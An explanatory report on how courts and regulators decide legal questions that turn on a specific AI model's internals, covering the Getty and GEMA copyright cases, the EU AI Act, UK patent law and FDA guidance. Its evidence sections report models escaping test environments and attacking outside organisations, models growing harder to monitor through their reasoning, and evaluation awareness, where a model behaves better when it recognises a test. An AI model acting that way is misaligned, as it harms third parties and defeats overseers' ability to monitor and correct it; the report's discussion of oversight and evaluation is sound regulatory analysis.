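# Regulatory Determinations That Depend on the Internals of a Specific AI System

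## What a model-specific determination is

Some legal decisions about artificial intelligence depend on a technical fact about one particular AI model, such as what its training left inside it, how much computation the training took, or whether the company that made it can still change it. Courts, regulators and government departments that buy software all make such decisions. They often have little technical background and must rely on facts that the company holds, and the company may have replaced the model before the decision comes out.

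Two judgments from November 2025 are good examples. On 4 November, the English High Court of Justice held in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, was not an infringing copy of the photographs that had helped to train it. Seven days later, LG München I, a regional court in Munich, held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that two of OpenAI's language models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs. Brechtel (2025), in *German And U.K. Courts Diverge On Whether AI Models Infringe Copyright*, attributes the different results partly to copyright law, since the two countries define reproduction differently, and perhaps most of all to the evidence. The Munich judges had seen a chatbot produce recognisable lyrics in response to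 simple questions, and the English judge was shown nothing comparable.

### The five links

A model-specific determination is a ruling, classification or designation whose outcome depends on how a particular AI model was built or works. Plenty of litigation about AI falls outside this definition. For example, long stretches of the High Court of Justice judgment concern who owned which photographs and under what licence. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith could have settled those points without knowing what a neural network is, but she wrote that she needed a clear understanding "of what Stable Diffusion actually is" to decide whether it was a copy.

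Every such determination has five parts, and a failure in any one of them undoes the result. The first is a *legal question*, such as whether an article is an infringing copy, expressed in legal terms that were usually written without machine learning in mind. The second is a *technical proxy*, a measurable technical fact that someone chooses to represent what matters legally. The third is *evidence* of that fact, and the fourth is the decision-maker's *finding* on the evidence. The fifth is the finding's *scope*, which is limited to a particular version of a particular model, accessed by users in a particular way, until someone shows that the finding applies more widely.

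The trade mark part of the Getty case has all five. Getty, which licenses photographs, complained that Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures bearing a version of Getty's watermark. The legal question was whether Stability AI, the company behind the model, had infringed Getty's trade marks in the United Kingdom. Before reaching that question, the High Court of Justice had to establish as a technical fact whether a given version put watermarks on pictures in real use, for at least one British user. The evidence included Getty's own experiments, internal messages between Stability's staff, posts on Reddit and the reports of expert witnesses. The judge found that versions 1.x and 2.x had done so and that two later versions, SD XL and 1.6, had not. For 1.x, the finding applied only to people who had used the model through Stability's own online services.

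Getty had asked the judge to infer that the later versions behaved like the earlier ones. She refused because the evidence was against it. Stability's staff had worked on the watermark problem before releasing SD XL, and Getty's employees and lawyers had searched Discord, Twitter and Reddit without finding one example from the later versions. Getty's experiments produced four watermarked pictures from them, but the judge gave these no weight because there was no evidence that real users wrote prompts like Getty's.

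The step from legal question to proxy is easy to miss because nobody has to state it. On copyright, the two courts used slightly different proxies, so the same model could pass one test and fail the other. The English judge asked whether the model's weights had ever stored or contained a copy. The Munich court (LG München I) asked whether the lyrics were in the model in a way that allowed them to be reproduced, and it expressly left open how memorisation works in detail.

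### Facts about one model and facts about AI

Lawyers already have terms for the difference between a fact about one model and a fact about models in general. The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis coined them: "adjudicative fact" and "legislative fact". *§ 44.02 Adjudicative and Legislative Facts* quotes his definition of adjudicative facts as "those to which the law is applied in the process of adjudication". These are the facts of the case, such as the value of the property in a theft trial. Legislative facts help someone decide what the rule should be. Proctor (2024) describes them as facts that are not unique to the parties and that may shape rules binding everyone.

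*Rule 201. Judicial Notice of Adjudicative Facts* governs when a federal court may accept an adjudicative fact without formal proof, and does not extend to legislative facts. As the law firm Proskauer points out, the drafters' notes confine the rule to "the facts of the particular case".

The line is not always sharp, and Proctor observes that people's instincts about where a fact belongs shift with its wording. For example, "Neural networks can memorise their training data" is a general proposition, useful to a parliament deciding whether to require tests for memorisation, while "This model memorised this song" is a specific finding that decides a lawsuit. In November 2025 both courts accepted the general proposition but reached opposite findings about the models before them. The High Court of Justice had an agreed technical primer which explained that deep networks can generalise and memorise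 at the same time, and LG München I cited computer science research that said much the same. Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion's weights contained any of its photographs, and there was no evidence that the model had memorised one. In Munich nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the nine lyrics, and the judges compared the texts with the chatbot's answers.

Summaries tend to omit the facts about the specific model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the English judge had dismissed the claim because a model trained on copyrighted images is not a copy of those images. This generalises to every such model and leaves out the fact on which the case rested, namely that both sides accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no copies. A company whose model had memorised a few hundred photographs would be unwise to rely on that summary. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*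 opens with the opposite generalisation, that training generative models on copyrighted lyrics without a licence violates German law. But LG München I held that an exception for text and data mining covers, in principle, the copying needed to assemble training data, though not the lyrics that stayed in the model. A developer who relied on the summary would stop training without licences, while one who followed the judgment would check what the model had retained.

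Applying a determination to a provider that was not a party also raises a fairness problem. That provider had no chance to bring its own evidence, and its model may have a different architecture, different training data and better filters. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision about OpenAI relates only to the nine lyrics at issue. The same Munich court gave a separate judgment on a music-generating model, with its own list of works, in LG München I (2026).

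A court's interpretation of the law can carry over to other models. The English judge read the statute to mean that an "infringing copy" must at some point have contained a copy, and a later court may adopt that reading for any model. Even these interpretations are provisional for now. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

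People also make the opposite mistake of treating a general fact as proof about one model. The experts in London agreed that no filter would remove every watermarked picture from the training data. The High Court of Justice accepted this but declined to find that the later versions produced watermarks in ordinary use, because nobody could say how many such pictures remained or what effect they had.

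### The technical terms

The AI models at issue in these cases are very large mathematical functions. Text or an image is converted into numbers, which go through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and software turns the resulting numbers into words or a picture. The *architecture* is the plan of the calculation, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. OpenAI's models use the transformer architecture, in which a mechanism called attention calculates how much each part of the input matters for the task. Stable Diffusion starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the user's description.

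The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that fill in this plan. Two models can share an architecture but behave differently because their weights differ. The weights are stored in an ordinary computer file, which is 3.44 gigabytes for versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. A reader can learn very little by opening the file. As LG München I recorded, nobody yet fully understands what each layer of a neural network does.

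*Training* sets the weights, which begin as random values. Software runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch. For Stable Diffusion, the target was the noise that the software had added to a training picture. For a language model, it is typically the next piece of text. One example has little influence because each change depends on all the examples in the batch. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI, for instance, trained its models on selected prompts paired with ideal answers and then on human ratings of alternative answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fact established about the model beforehand may no longer hold.

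A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures the computation used to train the model. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. A chip that sustained a thousand trillion operations per second would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

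Developers release models in *versions*, and for legal purposes a version is a particular set of weights. Some versions are snapshots of a single training run. Versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, for example, were "checkpoints", files that record the state of training at a given moment and allow it to continue from there. A product can keep the same name while the model behind it changes. The chatbot in the Munich case ran on several models in succession, and OpenAI had withdrawn one of the two at issue, model 4, from the German service on 30 April 2025, more than six months before the court ruled on it.

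Most language models do not give the same answer twice, and the reason is *random sampling*. The model assigns a raw score to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ* and *T* is a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they become 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2. At 0.5, the more likely token rises to almost 99%, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. The *seed* is the starting value for the random number generator, and the same seed produces the same series of random numbers. In Stable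 Diffusion, the word refers to the noisy image that generation starts from. A user who fixes the seed's number and changes nothing else gets the same picture again, or practically the same one.

The *model* is the architecture with its weights. The *system* is what people use, which includes the model, the chat window, the filters, the developer's standing instructions and anything else the company has added. Parties dispute where the model ends and the rest of the system begins. GEMA, the music rights society that sued OpenAI, argued before LG München I that the model always produces the same probabilities from the same input and that the randomness enters later, in the system. OpenAI replied that its technology had no separate step of that kind after the model. How users get access to the model also matters. The High Court of Justice found that downloading Stable Diffusion brought a copy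 of the model into the United Kingdom, but using it through Stability's website did not, because the servers were abroad.

Many systems also perform *retrieval*, which means they search the web or a document store while answering and insert what they find into the model's input. A chatbot that recites a poem may therefore have looked it up, so reciting it doesn't prove that the weights contain it. GEMA's lawyers switched off online search in the custom chatbots they built for their tests, so that any lyrics had to come from the model.

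*Memorisation* means that a model's weights retain part of the content of particular training items, and not only general patterns. *Extraction* means recovering that content by querying the model or examining its weights. The presumed main cause of memorisation is repetition, since training on a text that appears on hundreds of web pages adjusts the weights in the same direction hundreds of times. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a critique of the Munich ruling, stresses that memorised content arises from many parts of the network acting together. The meaning of the word "memorisation" is disputed. OpenAI told the Munich court that researchers use it only to mean that a model can generate text identical to its training data. Under that definition, memorisation would be a fact about the model's output, and the question of what its weights contain would remain open.

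### Five questions that turn on such facts

Five legal questions depend on facts of this kind, and they call for different evidence.

- Does a user control what a model produces? This bears on whether the user can count as the author of the result, and it depends on how far a prompt and the available settings fix the output when sampling is random.
- Does a model contain copyrighted works? Here the fact is memorisation of particular works.
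- Does a model contain personal data? The technical issue is again what the weights retain, but the test is whether somebody could extract information about an identifiable person.
- Did the training of a model use more computation than a legal threshold allows before stricter duties apply? Somebody has to count or estimate the FLOP.
- Does a supplier still control a model after delivering it? A buyer with security concerns, such as a defence ministry, needs to know who holds the weights and who can alter them or switch the model off.

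## Choosing the technical fact a rule turns on

Before anyone can measure a technical proxy, somebody has to choose it. A parliament may do so in a statute, a regulator in guidance or a judge in the middle of a case, and the choice settles what evidence everyone will need afterwards. The candidates fall into four groups:

- *An input to training*, such as the amount of computation or the data.
- *A technique or architecture*, such as machine learning or a neural network.
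- *A measured behaviour or capability*, such as whether Stable Diffusion put Getty's watermark on pictures in ordinary use.
- *A relation* between the model and other people, such as who can alter it or how many use it. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

Five tests help in choosing among candidate facts: whether the fact tracks the legal concern, whether the developer can know it before release, whether an outsider can verify it, whether it is hard to game, and how long it will keep the meaning it had when the rule was written.

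| Kind of fact | Tracks the concern | Known before release | Outsider can verify | Hard to game | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training input | Loosely | Yes | By estimate, or from the developer's records | Fairly, since computation costs money | Poorly, as better methods do more with less |
| Technique | Weakly | Yes | Yes, with the code or design documents | Not very, since developers can redesign or relabel | Poorly |
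| Behaviour or capability | Closely | In part | Yes, with access to the model | Not if the developer knows the test | The concern lasts, but the test ages |
| Relation | Closely, if the concern is control or reach | Control yes, user numbers no | From contracts and company records | Partly, since contracts can hide who has control in practice | Well, but it needs rechecking |

The first two tests conflict. A developer knows the technique from the day they choose it, but the same technique can sort spam or reject a job applicant, so it is only loosely tied to the harm. Behaviour is much more closely tied to the harm, but some of it appears only after the public has the model, as the watermarks did.

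### The EU's definition of an AI system

The EU AI Act's duties for AI systems depend on the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1), which has seven elements. Ordinary software has most of them, since it runs on a machine, works with some independence, serves an objective and produces output that affects its surroundings. The ability to learn after release is optional (a system "may" have it). The remaining element is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat inference as the indispensable condition that separates AI from other software.

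The Commission published the guidelines in draft on 6 February 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025) reported, and formally adopted them on 29 July. They bind nobody, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission accepts two families of technique as AI. One is machine learning. The other is the "logic- and knowledge-based" family, in which software draws conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have written down. The Commission then places four kinds of software outside the definition:

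- *Aids to mathematical optimisation.* A weather model may use machine learning to approximate turbulence and still fall outside, because the learned part only makes an established calculation faster.
- *Basic data processing.* Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards follow fixed instructions or merely describe data.
- *Classical heuristics.* The example is a chess program that looks ahead through the possible moves and scores each position with a formula. It has learned nothing from data.
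- *Simple prediction.* A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average may technically count as machine learning. The Commission excludes it because a basic statistical rule can match its performance.

Critics immediately objected to how the guidelines separated AI from other software. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties titled its response *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The final text is still inconsistent. It counts early medical expert systems as AI, although people wrote their rules, and it also counts "search and optimisation methods". Yet it excludes the chess program, which searches using rules that people wrote.

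Regression is even harder to classify, and more money depends on the answer. A logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a loan default, by fitting a weight to each of several factors in past data. That fits the Commission's description of supervised learning, which falls within the definition of an AI system. But the guidelines also exclude the acceleration or approximation of established methods, and they list "linear or logistic regression methods" among those methods. A bank that scores loan applicants this way could cite the exclusion, while its regulator could cite the description of supervised learning. The dispute has no practical effect for most software, because most AI systems carry no duties under the Act, but it matters for credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

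The exclusions also use different kinds of proxy. The definition starts from technique, but the temperature forecast is excluded because of its performance and the weather model because of its purpose. The Commission adds that long-established use may indicate basic data processing, but any successful method will eventually meet that condition. It provides no exhaustive list and closes by advising a look at the "specific architecture and functionality of a given system". Applying the definition therefore requires a determination about the specific model, or at least the specific system.

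### Is a neural network a computer program?

The British courts faced a similar question in patent law. Emotional Perception AI, a start-up, applied to patent a system that recommends music, videos or text likely to produce the same emotional response as a file the user has chosen. The system uses a neural network trained to position files by measurable properties, such as tempo and tone, so that files people perceive as similar lie close together. Under both the European Patent Convention and the UK's Patents Act 1977, "programs for computers" as such cannot be patented.

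NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026) traces the case from June 2022, when a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) upheld an examiner's objection. Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability in Emotional Perception* (2026) explains that the High Court reversed that decision in 2023 on the ground that a neural network was not a program. The Court of Appeal restored the hearing officer's decision in 2024. All three applied guidance from the 2006 case *Aerotel* on whether an invention made a new technical contribution once the excluded matter was set aside.

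On 11 February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the company's appeal but rejected its account of what a neural network is. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the company had argued that "computer" meant a conventional digital computer. The court said this would tie the Convention to whatever technology was prevalent and would leave out analogue and quantum machines. It defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data as desired. A network's weights and the arrangement of its layers are instructions under this definition, so the network is a program.

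Several facts that an engineer would think important make no legal difference. Under the UKIPO's notice to examiners, *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), it does not matter whether the manufacturer has fixed the weights permanently in a chip, whether a person or a training process produced the instructions, or whether anyone could have predicted the values of the weights.

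The company won because the court also replaced the *Aerotel* test with the European Patent Office's approach, under which the exclusion does not apply to a claim that involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. The company's claim met this test because it involved a database, a communications network and a user's device. Lawyers had argued for more than three years over whether a neural network is a program, but under the new test the answer no longer decided whether the exclusion applied.

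The technical argument returned at the next stage, where examiners must now carry out an "intermediate step" to identify the features that contribute to the technical character of the invention as a whole. Only those features count when they assess inventive step. Nobody had applied the intermediate step in the UK before, so the Supreme Court sent the case back to the hearing officer. An examination report in May 2026 found no inventive step, according to GJE's *Emotional Perception*, and a hearing followed in August.

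Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception and the limits of technical character at the UKIPO* gives an account of the argument by patent attorneys who watched the hearing. The company said that its training objective, making the two kinds of distance converge, was technical. The UKIPO asked whether a similar network would be technical if a bank used it to decide on loans. If the answer is no, two systems with identical internals can get different rulings because one handles music and the other handles credit records, and the network's design was never the deciding fact. The hearing officer had refused the patent again by 2 October, and World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* (2026) reports that the company's counsel complained of "archaic thinking".

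Officials do not yet apply the intermediate step consistently. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026) describes an early decision on virtual dial gauges for ships in which the hearing officer discarded most of the examiner's analysis and applied the step very differently. A disagreement over one application is weak evidence, but an applicant reading the notice today would struggle to predict the result.

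### Medical software that a doctor can check

American law on medical software uses a different sort of fact, namely whether a professional can check the advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can be one. In 2016 Congress took some of this software out of the definition. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

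1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, and not rely primarily on the software.

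Much of what FDA (2026) recommends for meeting the fourth condition is documentation. The developer should state the software's purpose and intended users, list the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was built, what data was used, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software". A summary of the method is enough, whether that method is a panel of experts or machine learning, so nobody has to trace an answer back through a network's weights.

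The FDA also says that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic was applied to the particular patient, for instance how the patient's data match the criteria in a guideline. Software that follows a written guideline can easily show this, but a neural network usually can't. It is unclear how far good documentation makes up for that, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the agency did not address.

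The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. A doctor in a hurry cannot review the basis for a recommendation, and people rely more on automated advice under pressure, a tendency known as automation bias. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth condition however well its maker explains it. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to oversee a program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours as a device, even though the two programs' calculations could be almost the same. Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

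This proxy does well on the first test, because the danger is a doctor following bad advice without noticing. But it is easier to game than it looks, because the statute's criterion is what the software is *intended* to enable, and a developer can largely meet that with careful labelling even if no doctor reads the label. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, which would produce better evidence.

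### The case for neutral wording

The Supreme Court's reasoning is a good statement of the case for technology-neutral law, which describes what a thing does without naming the technique behind it. Such law still applies when technology changes, and it prevents an easy way of avoiding the rule. If the judges had limited "program" to conventional computers, an applicant could have escaped the exclusion by building the same network into a special chip, with the same weights and output. Neutral wording also gives the same treatment to products that do the same job and carry the same risk.

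Neutral wording only postpones the technical question until enforcement, when somebody still has to answer it. *Emotional Perception AI* (Dalton, Moir and colleagues, 2026) argues that the judgment moved most of the decision about patentability to the intermediate step. Similarly, legislators in Brussels chose the broad verb "infers", and officials then had to say whether a chess program infers. In Washington, the undefined term is "time-critical". Examiners and agency staff, who have less authority than a legislature, end up deciding, and companies learn the answer after they have built the product.

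The reply is right about where the question goes, but it does not show that naming a technique would have worked better. The EU's list of excluded techniques led to its own disputes. Deciding later also has an advantage, because the official can examine an actual system instead of guessing what engineers will build. Whether that advantage is worth the uncertainty depends largely on how many people the uncertainty affects.

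### When a bright line is cheaper

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gives the standard analysis of this trade-off. It distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, is decided before anyone drives, while the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, is decided afterwards, when a court rules on what was excessive. A rule takes more work to write, because someone must do the research in advance, but a standard takes more work to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would say and every court has to work it out. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on how often the law will be used.

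In simplified form, suppose that a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard, that each decision costs *r* under the rule and *s* under the standard, and that *n* decisions arise. The rule is cheaper when

*n* × (*s* − *r*) > *F*

As a hypothetical example, if the rule costs an extra €2 million in research and saves €50,000 in advice and litigation per decision, it pays for itself after 40 decisions.

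Two of the five tests fit into this formula. A proxy that tracks the concern badly produces wrong results, which add to *r*. If they make *r* larger than *s*, no number of decisions will justify the rule. A proxy that goes out of date quickly reduces *n*, because only decisions made before the next rewrite count. The FDA issued its previous guidance on clinical software in September 2022, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, and that guidance lasted a little over three years. The agency issued the first replacement on 6 January 2026 and superseded it 23 days later.

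By this reasoning, a bright-line rule would suit the EU's definition of an AI system better than case-by-case assessment. Anyone who sells software in Europe may have to ask whether it is an AI system, so the question will come up very often, and most of that software is simple enough for a bright line to classify correctly. Yet the Commission rules out any "automatic determination" and wants each system judged on its own characteristics. A short list of excluded methods, with a definite answer on regression, would misclassify some systems but make many legal opinions unnecessary.

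Disputes over whether a defence supplier can still alter a delivered model are the opposite case. They are rare, the contracts differ, and a mistake could be very expensive, so it makes sense to pay for a full inquiry each time. In Kaplow's analysis, a standard can also become a rule, because a decision that binds later courts settles what the standard requires in future cases. Patent applicants in Britain are waiting for such a decision on the intermediate step.

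A legislature can also combine the two, with a bright line that settles ordinary cases and a right to contest the result. The AI Act presumes that a model that crosses its compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, but allows the provider to argue that it does not.

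## Obtaining the technical facts

The company that trained a model usually holds most of the evidence about it, including the weights, the records of the training run and the results of its own tests. An outsider may start with little more than the company's website. Courts and officials can obtain evidence in several ways, from reading what the company has published to examining the weights on its servers. The less intrusive methods are quick and cheap but depend on the company's candour. The more intrusive ones need legal powers and skilled staff, and they put trade secrets at risk.

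A sensible inquiry starts with the least intrusive method that could settle the question, and the law sometimes requires this. Under the EU's AI Act, officials checking a company's compliance may test its model only if the information they have gathered in writing is insufficient.

### What a company publishes or volunteers

Developers publish user guides, technical reports and model cards, which summarise a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. These documents are decent evidence of how a product works for its users. For example, the US Copyright Office relied on Midjourney's documentation when it considered how much control the image generator gives people. But they are weak evidence on anything the company would rather not discuss, and they often cover a whole product line when the dispute concerns one version.

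Even a legal duty to publish may yield little information. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many providers had published only cursory information or none.

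Some developers publish their models' weights, as Stability AI did with versions of Stable Diffusion. An investigator can then run the model on their own machine without the company's filters or knowledge. But the training data and the records of computation usually stay private.

A company can give a decision-maker more detail than its publications contain, because the decision-maker can ask questions. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, calls these conversations "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes them as a first tool of choice, with formal powers available when dialogue is not enough.

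The limits of this approach became clear in the summer of 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. Both also handed over documents voluntarily, but when a company chooses what to hand over, the reader cannot see what it left out. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

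An admission in a lawsuit, such as Getty's about what Stable Diffusion stored, is much better evidence, because a judge can safely rely on a concession that hurts the side making it.

Public consultation, which reaches people outside the company, works well for general questions, such as how to run a good test. In July 2026, for example, experts from 19 organisations discussed with the AI Office what qualifications outside testers of AI models should have. Consultation rarely settles a fact about one model, because outsiders don't know the answer and the company has no duty to reply. It can help when users can see the model's behaviour for themselves. A call for examples might have found the watermarked pictures that Getty's staff searched for on social media.

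### Formal requests for information

In English litigation, each side must normally disclose relevant documents to the other, including documents that damage its own case. Disclosure typically produces documents like the messages in which Stability's staff discussed watermarks. They are valuable because engineers wrote them while solving a problem, without thinking that a judge might read them.

The European Commission's AI Office has a similar power under the AI Act. *Article 91* allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep and for any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

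The Commission can also send a request when its Scientific Panel asks for one. On 1 June, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts. At least a third of the members must authorise the panel's request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

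The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider broke the Act's main rules, ignored a request, gave a misleading answer or refused access to its model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has no lower maximum for either.

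The power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office issued its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. The AI Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models (the Act's stricter tier for the most capable models) about their additional duties.

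*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It asked the larger group, including developers who had not published the summary of their training data, about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

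The Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Commission spokesperson's account of the questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability, are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If that text becomes less informative, the company and anyone who depends on its records will know less. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on monitoring and loss of control on 9 October.

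By 6 December the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. The dispute affects what evidence the Commission can request as well as any fine, because Article 91 covers only information needed to assess compliance. A company could argue that questions about exempt research fall outside that article.

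Even a formal request produces only what the company writes down. In November 2026, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the letter objects that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. The objection is largely right, because the threat of a fine for a false figure deters nobody if officials cannot tell that the figure is false.

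Officials can reduce the problem by requesting the records behind a number as well as the number itself, which Article 91 is broad enough to allow. For computation, these records would include the cloud provider's invoices, the training job logs and the settings files. To misreport the number, a company would have to falsify all of them consistently, and other firms hold some of them.

### Testing through an interface

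An API, or application programming interface, lets a computer program send prompts to a model and receive its answers. Testing a model this way requires no access to trade secrets and often no permission, since an ordinary customer can do it, much as GEMA's lawyers did for the Munich case.

Testing a system through its interface is a good way to show that it does something, but a much worse way to show that it never does, because a filter may be hiding material that the weights contain, or an untried prompt might have succeeded. Testing also reveals little about how much computation went into training or who can alter the model. A tester may not even know which version is answering unless the company identifies it and keeps it fixed during the test.

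Investigators who test a system as customers must work within the company's limits, and the company can see their prompts, recognise their account and treat it differently. Official access can remove some of these obstacles. When the Commission demands access, it may specify how quickly the interface must respond and how many requests it must handle, so that a provider cannot offer a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

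Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, warns about "evaluation awareness", in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This recognition sometimes appears in the model's written reasoning, but when it does not, evaluators who read only the output will miss it. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound for any question about how a model would behave outside a test. The argument matters less for memorisation, because a recited song is evidence of memorisation whether or not the model recognised the test.

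### Weights, code and the running system

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the EU's AI Office go further and evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may do this to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, though only for systemic-risk models. A typical trigger is a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, which needs a simple majority of the panel's members. The office may, but need not, first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

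The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline for access. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and it may include:

- *The weights.* An examiner can run the model without the company's filters and read the exact probability it assigns to each next word of a song or a home address, including words that random sampling would seldom produce. The weights also reveal the number of parameters, which helps in estimating the computation, but they do not record how much data the company used.
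- *The source code.* Training code and its settings can show how the company filtered its data and how long training was meant to run. The code of the finished product shows whether a chatbot searches the web before it answers.
- *The hosting infrastructure.* These are the machines that run the model. Their access controls show who can replace the weights, change the filters or switch the service off.
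- *The system state.* This includes the numbers that the model is calculating while it answers. An examiner may inspect and modify them, for instance by changing a value halfway through to see how the answer changes.

Researchers can work around evaluation awareness by modifying the model's internal state. They find the pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and check whether the model then behaves worse. Apollo Research mentions that alignment evaluations of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, used this kind of steering.

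The Commission may also demand every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, among other forms of access. Officials therefore don't need to know in advance what internal tools exist. For example, if the provider's engineers can query an unreleased version without safeguards, the Commission can demand to do the same. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

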